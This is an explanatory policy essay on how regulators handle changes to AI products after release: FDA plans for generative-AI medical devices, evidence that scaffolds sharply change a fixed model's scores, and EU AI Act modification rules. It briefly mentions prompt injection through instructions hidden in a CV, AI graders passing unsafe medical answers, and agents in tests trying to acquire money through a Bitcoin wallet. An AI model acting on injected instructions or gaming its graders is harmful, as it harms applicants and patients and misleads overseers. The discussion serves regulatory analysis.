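The maker of an insulin controller can specify how accurate a pump must be and check that a partner's pump meets the specification. By contrast, a company that builds a medical device on another firm's language model may not know what data the developer used to train the model, how the developer tested it, or when the developer will replace it. The company still has to show the FDA that the device is safe, because it is the one selling it.

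The FDA's fullest account of how it might regulate these products is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026 (docket FDA-2026-N-7874). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA states that it is not proposing policy in it or indicating what evidence it will expect from applicants. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. The paper contains 26 questions for the public, who had until October 19 to respond.

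Formal policy could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA followed its 2019 discussion paper on AI software with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, including those on the first change control plans.

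### Whether the FDA has cleared one

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has cleared any device that uses a large language model. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the agency did not appear to have authorized a generative AI device. MedTech Dive reported after the FDA's discussion paper came out that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. But according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc (K253281) on December 23, 2025.

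They may be counting different things. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside. This suggests that a language model talks with the user while fixed rules settle the medical question, and a clinician supervises. If so, the product would count as a device that contains a language model, but not as one in which a language model makes the medical judgment.

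Innolitics, a consultancy, sells help with such clearances, and the other two sources don't mention UpDoc. Still, Innolitics gives a precise number and date, so the FDA probably did clear the product. Whether the product counts as generative AI is unsettled.

The FDA seems never to have authorized a device in which a language model decides what to tell a patient. One candidate for authorization is a patient-facing app from RecovryAI. The Congressional Research Service reports that the app received a breakthrough designation in March 2026, which gives the company more contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell the app.

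### What can change

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for people who have just gone home after heart surgery. A patient types that her ankles are swollen, and the assistant gives advice and tells her whether to call her surgeon. The company rents the language model from its developer and sends each message to the model over the internet.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six parts of such a device that the FDA expects will change: the underlying model, the prompts, the retrieval strategy, the guardrails, the orchestration logic and the user interface. In the assistant, the prompt is a standing instruction on how to answer. The retrieval system finds the relevant pages of the hospital's discharge instructions and adds them to the patient's message. A guardrail blocks any reply that names a drug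 dose. The orchestration logic sets the order of the steps, such as checking for signs of an emergency before drafting a reply.

Only one of the six is a change to the model. The other five are largely changes to the scaffold.

Even a new prompt can have large effects. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a prompt meant to stop medical models from giving overconfident answers. The prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, as graded by an AI, but it also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

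### The two-axis risk grid

The FDA is considering a grid for judging the risk of each device function. One axis is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

The law firm Crowell & Moring describes four positions on the first axis. A function may give information without directing anyone to act, as when it calculates the risk of a future heart attack. It may give information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to go to an emergency department. It may act under a clinician's supervision or entirely by itself.

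The second axis can outweigh the first. Innolitics reports that, in the FDA's examples, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid and advice about adjusting insulin ranks high, though both functions only provide information. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

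Companies could not lower a device's position just by changing its wording. The FDA suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. The agency would also consider how a conversation could realistically develop, since a chat that begins with general information may end with an instruction. It would count both too much and too little caution as errors. An assistant that sent every patient with swollen ankles to the emergency department would never miss a crisis among them, but it would cause anxiety and unnecessary treatment, and patients might stop trusting it.

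The grid resembles the usual way engineers score risk, which combines probability with severity. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that the first axis stands in for probability, because errors are more likely to cause harm when nobody is checking. This may work better for software, because engineers often can't estimate the probability of a failure but can usually tell whether a person will see the output before it has any effect.

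The grid is useful for scaffolds because a device's position on it can change even when the model stays the same. For example, if the company connects its assistant to the hospital's ordering system so that it can order blood tests, the assistant moves from directing action to taking it.

The FDA has not attached consequences to those positions. Covington's lawyers note that the agency doesn't explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to Classes I to III, or which functions count as medical devices. A company could therefore use the grid to see that a new tool had made its product riskier, but not whether the product needed a new review.

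### Testing the finished device

Patients can ask the heart-surgery assistant anything, and it may word its answer differently each time, so the company can't test every input. The FDA compares this with the training of doctors, who take exams on a sample of the cases they might meet and then practice under supervision.

Benchmarking, the equivalent of the exam, means running the device through standard sets of test cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements from the FDA's paper in four groups. The third column below applies them to the assistant and is not from the FDA.

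| Group | What the FDA would test | A possible test of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within its purpose, admitting uncertainty | A patient mentions chest pain late in a long chat about diet |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations, communication | A patient reports weight gain, and the assistant should ask how fast it happened |
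| Generalizability | Consistent answers, and equal performance across groups of patients | The same symptom in twenty phrasings, including ones with spelling mistakes |
| Agentic conduct | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, pausing for a person before irreversible actions | The ordering system returns another patient's record |

The FDA would choose elements based on the device's purpose and risk. The last group applies only to agents, and testing it would require testing the scaffold, because detection of tool errors can't be tested in a model without tools. A pause for human approval also has to be built into the software. If a programmer removed the pause to save time, the device could fail this element even though its medical knowledge was as good as before.

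Many health care agents would never face these tests. Hall Render explains that agents that coordinate care, handle clinical documentation or contact patients may not be medical devices, while one that controls another device or takes clinically significant action may be. The FDA asks whether agents that are devices need more oversight because they act in several steps, use outside tools and give people fewer chances to intervene.

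Clinical confirmation is the equivalent of supervised practice. The least demanding approach is to run the device on past patients' messages. In shadow deployment, the device runs alongside real care, but clinicians don't see its output. Actors can play patients, or clinicians can grade the device's handling of real cases. The most demanding approach is a prospective study, possibly a randomized trial. The FDA does not think every device would need one.

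Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device companies already do. But she notes that companies normally derive their acceptance criteria from a specification of what the device should do, and the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a device with open-ended outputs. Without a specification, it is hard to say what passing a test means or what a later version must preserve.

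### Re-benchmarking and other forms of change control

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering several ways to control changes. These range from having the company record a change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorization before the company makes it, with a predetermined change control plan in between. The FDA is also asking which changes companies should be able to handle in their own quality systems.

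After a change to the prompt, the retrieval system or the model, the company would run the benchmark again and compare the results with the original ones. This suits generative devices because it doesn't depend on tracing how the change will affect the rest of the product, and nobody can tell by reading a new prompt which answers it will alter.

The FDA acknowledges that companies may struggle to specify generative AI changes fully in advance, which may make plans harder to write for these devices. But the embolism company didn't have to predict its new weights, and a plan for the assistant could similarly name the parts that may change, the benchmark, and the scores every version must reach on it.

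If the company corrects a spelling mistake in the assistant's interface, it could just note the change in its own records. Moving to the next version of the same model seems suitable for a plan, since the company knows it will want to do this and can prepare the tests. Connecting the assistant to the ordering system probably needs FDA authorization, because the original benchmark didn't test whether the assistant orders the right things for the right patients, and running it again would miss that risk.

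Benchmark scores can also be misleading when the tests are public. Innolitics reports that the FDA is concerned about data contamination, in which a model was trained on the test questions. A newer model could then score higher without giving patients better advice. The FDA asks whether independent organizations could keep test sets secret and run some of the assessments.

### Using an AI to grade the changes

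Clinicians have to grade the assistant's answers, because there is no single correct answer to compare them with. This grading is expensive if the company tries 30 prompts a month. The FDA appears willing to let a language model do some of it, as long as the grader is independent of both the device company and the developer of the assistant's underlying model.

Two evaluations give reason to be cautious about AI graders. In an evaluation of a pediatric system, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, AI graders passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In the other, they were little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. A grader that misses omissions might pass a reply that never tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance.

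The problem gets worse when the company uses the grades to choose between versions, for example by keeping whichever of the 30 prompts scores highest. If the grader doesn't detect missing warnings, a prompt that leaves them out loses no points and may gain some for brevity or a friendlier tone. If the company repeated this every month, scores could rise while the advice got worse. Like bio-creep, this can happen even when every version passes its test, but comparing each version with a fixed baseline would not prevent it if the same grader scored both.

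Abou Mrad and colleagues want companies to compare the new version directly with the one it would replace, using cases that were not used to choose the new version. The people assessing the answers should not know which version produced them or how the AI graded them. The FDA's paper does not specify what evidence a company needs for a change that an AI grader selected. For changes under an authorized plan, the researchers propose that the company document an independent clinical evaluation. They acknowledge that the field is young and that 19 of their 66 references are preprints, but the failures they describe are serious enough to justify the extra test.

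### When the model's developer makes the change

The assistant can also change even if its manufacturer does nothing. The developer might adjust the model on its own servers, so that the same message gets a different answer on Tuesday than it did on Monday. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes.

The ordinary rules don't fit this case well. Lenz points out that the FDA's quality rules require new testing after release when the design changes. A manufacturer that hasn't changed its design might never run the tests, even though its device now behaves differently.

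According to Covington, the FDA asks about contracts and technical controls as remedies. Innolitics recommends that the manufacturer negotiate the right to keep using a fixed version of the model and to receive notice before the developer changes or withdraws it. With a fixed version, the manufacturer can test a new model before deciding whether to switch. But a small device company may have little power to negotiate, and it will have to switch if the developer stops running the old version.

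The technical control is frequent testing. An Innolitics author suggested to the FDA in 2024 that a company could test performance every night to catch unannounced changes. This would catch a large change quickly, but small ones are harder to detect. If the assistant handles 90 percent of 500 test cases correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 87 to 92 percent, so a fall to 88 percent could easily be chance. Using the same cases every night would make small changes easier to notice, but only on the kinds of cases in the set.

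### Master files and the model behind the device

A manufacturer can't give the FDA information it doesn't have about the model, so the agency asks whether model developers would file that information directly, using an existing program for confidential records called device master files. A developer could describe its model's architecture, training data, known failures, guardrails and performance across patient groups, and commit to giving notice of updates. With the developer's permission, a device company could then refer to the file in its own submission without seeing the contents.

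This would save work when many companies build on one model, since the FDA could consult the same file each time. The FDA would not be approving the model itself, and each company would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

The weakness is that filing would be voluntary, and the FDA recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that sells mainly to office workers and programmers may not want to give a regulator its training details for the sake of a few medical customers. Innolitics thinks a file could give a developer a competitive advantage, because device companies would prefer a model that made FDA review easier. That advantage could persuade developers to file if medical customers became a large enough market. A promise to give notice before updates would probably be the most useful part of the file for change control, but only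 if the developer kept it.

The FDA would evaluate the final device, as the company intends people to use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that prompts, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the interface all affect performance, so testing the model alone is unlikely to show that a medical device built on it works. A frontier model license, by contrast, would apply to the model itself, and the scaffolds would come later.

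Suppose 200 companies build medical devices on the same model. The FDA would examine 200 devices without deciding whether the model itself was acceptable. A licensing authority would examine the model and might never see the devices. It could discover that the model had a capability that would be dangerous in any setting, which the FDA would have no reason to look for when reviewing a heart-surgery assistant. But the authority would not know which instructions, tools and safeguards the companies had added.

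The FDA can review finished products because each one has a company that applied for permission and an intended use that helps determine which tests matter. A master file would also give the FDA some information about the language model, but the model's developer would not become the applicant for any device. The company that built the product would remain responsible for it.

### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

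The FDA also asks whether it should allow a device onto the market with less certainty about its benefits and risks, provided the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change to the model. Independent clinicians would review samples of real conversations. The company would also watch for drift in the patients, the data or the device's components.

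Innolitics calls this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a device in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. This argument is strongest for products that change often, because old test results may no longer apply to the version in use. Innolitics' author proposed the same trade to an FDA advisory committee in 2024, and its customers would benefit from cheaper applications.

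Patients who use the device before anyone finds the problem may be harmed, and rare errors may take a long time to find. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, clinicians who review a random 500 have about a 61 percent chance of seeing none. They would have to review about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5 percent. Patients could have many thousands of conversations with a popular assistant before clinicians finish that review. The trade-off is therefore easier to defend for functions where a single error does little harm.

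According to Lenz, the FDA has suggested something similar in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, which allowed data collected after sale to resolve some questions about effectiveness, but the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, while the ideas for testing before sale appear to fit within existing processes. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has already ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment.

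### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a round-up of the responses. One of the longer industry comments came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that says it drew on the views of device manufacturers, health systems and foundation model providers.

The Chamber supports the idea of a risk grid but wants the FDA to use it only to manage risks and decide how much evidence to expect. It objects to using a device's grid position to determine its legal class or route to market. It also wants objective criteria for placing devices on the grid, with worked examples, because two manufacturers could otherwise describe similar products differently.

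Another concern is that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries rather than the risk. This also applies to changes to approved devices. If taking action triggered a review but directing action didn't, a company might have its assistant fill in an order for blood tests and leave a busy nurse to click "approve". The company would avoid the review, though the nurse might approve every order. The Chamber proposes that requirements rise gradually with risk. That would reduce the incentive, but any rule about when a company must seek authorization still needs a boundary.

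The Chamber also opposes treating devices for patients as riskier by default, and prefers tests of defined tasks to claims of general "competency". Testing defined tasks is reasonable, since a device could have a high average score and still fail at the one task that matters. But patients will ask the heart-surgery assistant about things outside its defined tasks, so the company also has to test how the assistant responds to those questions.

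The FDA has not committed to a next step, but a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency intends the paper to "inform the development of future guidance". According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, has released a draft bill that would give the FDA new authority to evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The committee says this would help newer and better versions of AI tools reach patients. It is accepting comments on the draft until December 1.

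## How much scaffolds and tools change what a fixed model can do

A licensing authority could ignore scaffolds if they hardly changed what an approved model can do. To measure their effect, researchers have to keep a model's weights fixed and vary the software around them. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI reasoning, did this in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model's best score was 62.7 percent with one scaffold and 99.9 percent with another.

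### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The test, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small puzzle games on a grid of colored squares. Players get no instructions and have to work out the goal themselves. An AI earns credit only for levels it completes, and less if it uses more moves than people did. Whoever builds the harness still has many choices to make, such as whether the model sees pictures or symbols, what it remembers and whether it can run code, according to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026).

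ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The model can write notes to itself and must decide what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when a session gets long, it summarizes the earlier part (compaction).

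| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

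The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is about as large when the setting is the same, at 36 points with maximum effort. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter than it did in the Standard harness at any setting. It also cost less to run in the Provider Adapter at every setting.

OpenAI had published the likely reason in late July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the session passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote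 about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results with Astra are consistent with these findings.

ARC Prize concludes that the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The foundation will publish both scores from now on. It does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

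Mixing up the two harnesses makes the new model look better than it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points. Changing Astra's harness then added 37 more. So on this test, changing the scaffold had a somewhat smaller effect than moving to a new generation of model, but one of the same order of magnitude.

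The Standard harness may well have lowered Astra's score, rather than the Provider Adapter raising it, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. Even so, a model has no natural score "without a scaffold", because something always has to pass it the question and control what it remembers. An authority that tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what customers could do with it.

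The authority would also have to consider scaffolds that ARC Prize excludes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings open to all customers but rules out harnesses made specifically for the test. That rule is sensible for comparing models, but people who want to misuse a model can build a scaffold for that purpose.

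NVIDIA claims that AVO, a more elaborate agent system, raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified starting score of 30.2 percent, but the 100 percent is NVIDIA's own figure.

### Mathematics, coding and cybersecurity

Google's AI co-mathematician is a scaffold for research mathematics, built mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A coordinating agent divides a problem among other agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs, while reviewer agents look for mistakes. The research organization Epoch AI tested the system on the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch's staff entered the problems, so the developers never saw them.

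*AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48 percent), while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 19 percent. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, and failed on two that at least one other system had solved.

This comparison isolates the scaffold's effect less well than the one for Astra. One of the agents can call a different Google system, Gemini Deep Think, so the weights weren't strictly the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a scaffold, since Epoch normally gives models a Python interpreter and limits how much text they can generate. The co-mathematician used its own tools, had no such limit and could work on a problem for 48 hours. Some of the 29-point gain may come from more computation.

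It is hard to tell how much of a scaffold's gain comes from good design and how much from extra computation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, including one that asks a coding agent to stop and report its difficulties. Within each set-up, the scaffolds that scored higher also cost more to run. The extra computation may have caused the higher scores, but an agent that reaches more levels also has more to compute. Astra is a counterexample, because its better harness was cheaper.

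The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute compares the best available agents on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, with the best models in a minimal scaffold. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. Even the newest model in a minimal scaffold generally did worse than the previous generation's best agent. This is weaker evidence than the other results because the institute compared the leaders in each category and did not hold one model fixed.

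The UK AI Security Institute found that better scaffolds and access to tools consistently improved results in cybersecurity, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. About 8 percent of the institute's tasks could be solved with a budget of 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) but not with 10 million. The institute says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

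A licensing authority might not need to separate the effect of a scaffold's design from the effect of the extra tokens it uses. If a scaffold lets a model break into a network, it matters little whether the cause was clever design or five times as many tokens. The approved weights are unchanged either way. But the cause affects how many people could afford to carry out the break-in.

### Compute-equivalent gain

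A gain of 36 points on puzzle games is hard to compare with 29 points in mathematics. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the scaffold.
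2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the scaffold.
3. Estimate C′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches p* without the scaffold.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the result is 5, the scaffold is worth as much on that test as training the model with five times the computation.

One example is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a scaffold in which a model writes several possible programs, tests them, reflects on the failures and continues from the most promising one. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its prompt. Outside estimates put the training computation at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these estimates, matching the gain from LATS without the scaffold would take more than ten times GPT-3.5's training computation.

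LATS achieved this by using much more computation for each problem. It tries five candidates at each of up to eight stages and calls the model twice per candidate, for up to 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls instead of one.

The estimate is a lower bound because there was no larger model to compare with. Davidson and colleagues also tried to calculate an exact figure for LATS on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which used about ten times the training computation, had raised scores by 15 points. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold. If every tenfold increase in training computation adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying that computation by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this figure very uncertain because they drew the trend from only two data points.

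Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Not all were scaffolds; several involved fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that changes the weights. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Almost none of these improvements would count toward a legal threshold based on training computation.

The measure is also undefined for many agents. If a model with no tools can't do a task at all, no amount of extra training would let it match the agent, so C′ doesn't exist. The result depends on which models the researchers compare. Prompting a model to reason step by step gave a gain of about 9 on some tests with one family of models, but much less with another.

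*Three Roles, One Model* (2026) describes a scaffold that uses three copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the main agent, a summarizer and a corrector. The scaffold roughly doubled the model's success rate on AppWorld, a test of everyday digital tasks, though only to 8.9 percent. That was still higher than the 7.1 percent scored by a model from another company with about four times as many weights.

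*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tests whether a model can learn to do without its scaffold. The researchers trained models to reproduce what a scaffolded model had done. Models of the same size as the scaffolded one never fully caught up, but larger ones narrowed or closed the gap. This fits the idea behind compute-equivalent gain, that a scaffold can partly substitute for a bigger model. The paper also gives a mathematical reason for the gap. If an unproven assumption about computation holds, a scaffold can run some search procedures that a model writing only a short chain of reasoning cannot.

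Gundlach, Brown and colleagues measured running costs using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and price of 18 models in different scaffolds. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given performance about tenfold per year, so that saving equals about two years of algorithmic progress. After they accounted for price and the choice of test, scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation in performance than models did, but this result depends on the particular scaffolds in the data, most of which appear on only one test.

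### Scaffolds that don't help

In the same data, many scaffolds made models perform worse. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialized one helped some models and hurt others. SWE-agent, a well-known coding scaffold, lowered the scores of some models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a scaffold may work less well with a developer's next model, particularly if the developer trains that model inside a scaffold of its own.

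Adding steps can also make results worse. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that solved 72.9 percent of the puzzles in an earlier ARC test by generating varied answers and having a model judge them together. The best figure it gives for a model alone is 54.2 percent, though it isn't clear that both used the same model. Land also tried detailed prompt templates and repeated refinement, but these made the candidate answers more alike and lowered the score.

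Some gains are limited to certain kinds of task. Toolformer, a small model that Davidson and colleagues discuss, learned to use several tools and beat a much larger model at arithmetic and factual questions, but it barely improved at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that some specialized scaffolds in their data are too closely tailored to one test to work on others. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that using software to improve an agent's harness automatically clearly helped on ARC-AGI-3. But the researchers had turned to that test because they expected clearer benefits on unfamiliar tasks that are still hard for agents.

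Simple scaffolds can also catch up with complex ones. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute saw signs that models in a minimal scaffold were catching up on SWE-bench with models in elaborate ones. It couldn't tell whether elaborate scaffolds were adding less, the test was becoming too easy, or the people building scaffolds had not yet adapted to newer models. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra with only two general settings did about as well as NVIDIA claims Opus 5 did in a complete agent system, although Astra is also a stronger model.

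Many scaffold changes will do little or nothing, which is a good argument against reviewing every one. It is a weaker argument against having a change trigger at all, because a single change can lift a model from 63 to 99 percent, and nobody seems able to predict reliably which change will. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous capabilities with the best available scaffolds and tools, and treating the results as a lower bound on what the model could do later.

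### Ability and reach

These measurements concern an agent's ability, meaning which tasks it can complete. Scaffolds also determine its reach, meaning what it can affect without a person taking the final step.

Suppose the retail company's agent reads 10,000 refund requests a month and gets 1 in 200 wrong. At first it only writes recommendations, and an employee can catch the 50 bad ones each month. The programmer then connects it to the payment system. The agent would get the same score on any test of how well it judges refunds, but the company now pays out or refuses 50 refunds a month by mistake.

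Infobae's *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un ajuste clave* (2026) points out that an assistant's errors in office work can have consequences outside the conversation, such as when it sends a file to the wrong person or accepts terms that nobody has read. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people increasingly trust agents to transfer assets.

The table gives rough judgments for the retail agent.

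| Change to the scaffold | Ability | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's reasoning between steps | Can rise sharply | Unchanged |
| Add a code interpreter with no internet access | Often rises | Little change |
| Add a web browser | Often rises | Rises, because the agent can submit forms |
| Connect the payment system | Unchanged | Rises sharply |
| Stop asking an employee to approve refunds | Unchanged | Rises sharply |

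Compute-equivalent gain can't measure a model's reach, because training can't give a model access to a bank account. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that researchers built from GPT-4, web search and a liquid-handling robot. It could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals. Without the robot, the same model could have written the instructions, but someone would have had to do the chemistry.

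A change trigger based on test scores would catch the change to Astra's harness but miss the payment system. One based on a list of connected tools would catch the payment system but could miss Astra's two settings, which don't connect the model to anything new.

A more capable model can also gain access to tools that its scaffold doesn't provide. In tests from 2023 that Davidson and colleagues cite, agents could search a computer for a password, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet. A more capable model in the same scaffold might succeed, and could then receive and send money even though nobody had connected it to a payment system.

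## What AI laws, treaty proposals and developers' policies say about changes after release

Lawmakers and AI companies have already written several change triggers for AI. To compare them, suppose the programmer at the retail company takes a released frontier model and, without training it further, writes a new scaffold and connects a code interpreter so that the agent can analyze sales. Does anyone have to assess the model or the agent again, and if so, who?

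### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models that companies build them on. Its strictest rules for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some are products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement.

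A provider is a company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment showing that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the company using the system does not plan to distribute the modified version. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose that the provider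 assessed.

This definition looks broader than the FDA's 510(k) rule because it has no word like "significantly". Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader still. It covers changes that "may affect" compliance, and its examples are a new operating system or software architecture. A new scaffold could easily count as a new software architecture.

The sales agent doesn't meet this condition, because sales analysis is not a high-risk use and there is no earlier conformity assessment to repeat. But suppose the company has bought a recruiting system that passed its assessment, and the programmer adds the same scaffold and code interpreter to it. This may change how the system ranks applicants, and it could let an applicant make the model run harmful code by hiding instructions in a CV. If the vendor didn't plan for the change, it is probably a substantial modification.

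*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, supports this reading. It lists external tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may alter a high-risk system's risks. The list is a suggestion for future European Commission guidance and has no legal force. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the paper's series support or input, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents.

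A full reassessment may also be less work than it sounds. CERRE points out that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that the change didn't affect. This saves less work when the change is a new scaffold, because a scaffold's effects are hard to trace.

### Changes that affect other systems

The definition of substantial modification applies to one system at a time. CERRE describes a hospital where this causes a problem. System A estimates each patient's risk from an operation. System B uses that estimate to suggest anesthetic doses, and system C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. Each comes from a different vendor and has passed its own assessment.

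The vendor of system A then retrains it on data from newer patients, under a change plan declared in advance. The estimates become more accurate for elderly patients, and the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But B and C were set up for the old estimates. If A now gives some patients lower scores, C may wait longer before it raises an alarm about them. Those patients may be less safe, even though C hasn't changed and no vendor has to reassess anything.

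Scaffolds create the same kind of dependence. The programmer at the retail company could change the agent's behavior without modifying the agent itself, by updating the search tool it relies on.

### Planned changes

The Act has its own version of a predetermined change control plan. For high-risk systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial conformity assessment and described in the technical documentation. González and colleagues regard this as the same basic concept as the FDA's plans. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

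A new scaffold doesn't fit this exemption well, because the model isn't learning. But the provider may not need the exemption, because the definition of substantial modification excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment, whether or not the system learns. The vendor of the recruiting system could therefore assess it with and without a code interpreter, and add the interpreter later.

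CERRE calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice because it determines who will have to do further assessments. This gives vendors a reason to describe their future changes broadly, but FDA reviewers can object to a plan that is too broad.

The EU often has no such reviewer. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), outside assessment bodies currently have a role in only one Annex III category, biometric systems. The vendor of a recruiting system, for example, assesses its own product, so it decides whether its own plan for future changes is good enough. By contrast, EU device law generally requires an outside body to assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices.

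### When the high-risk rules start to apply

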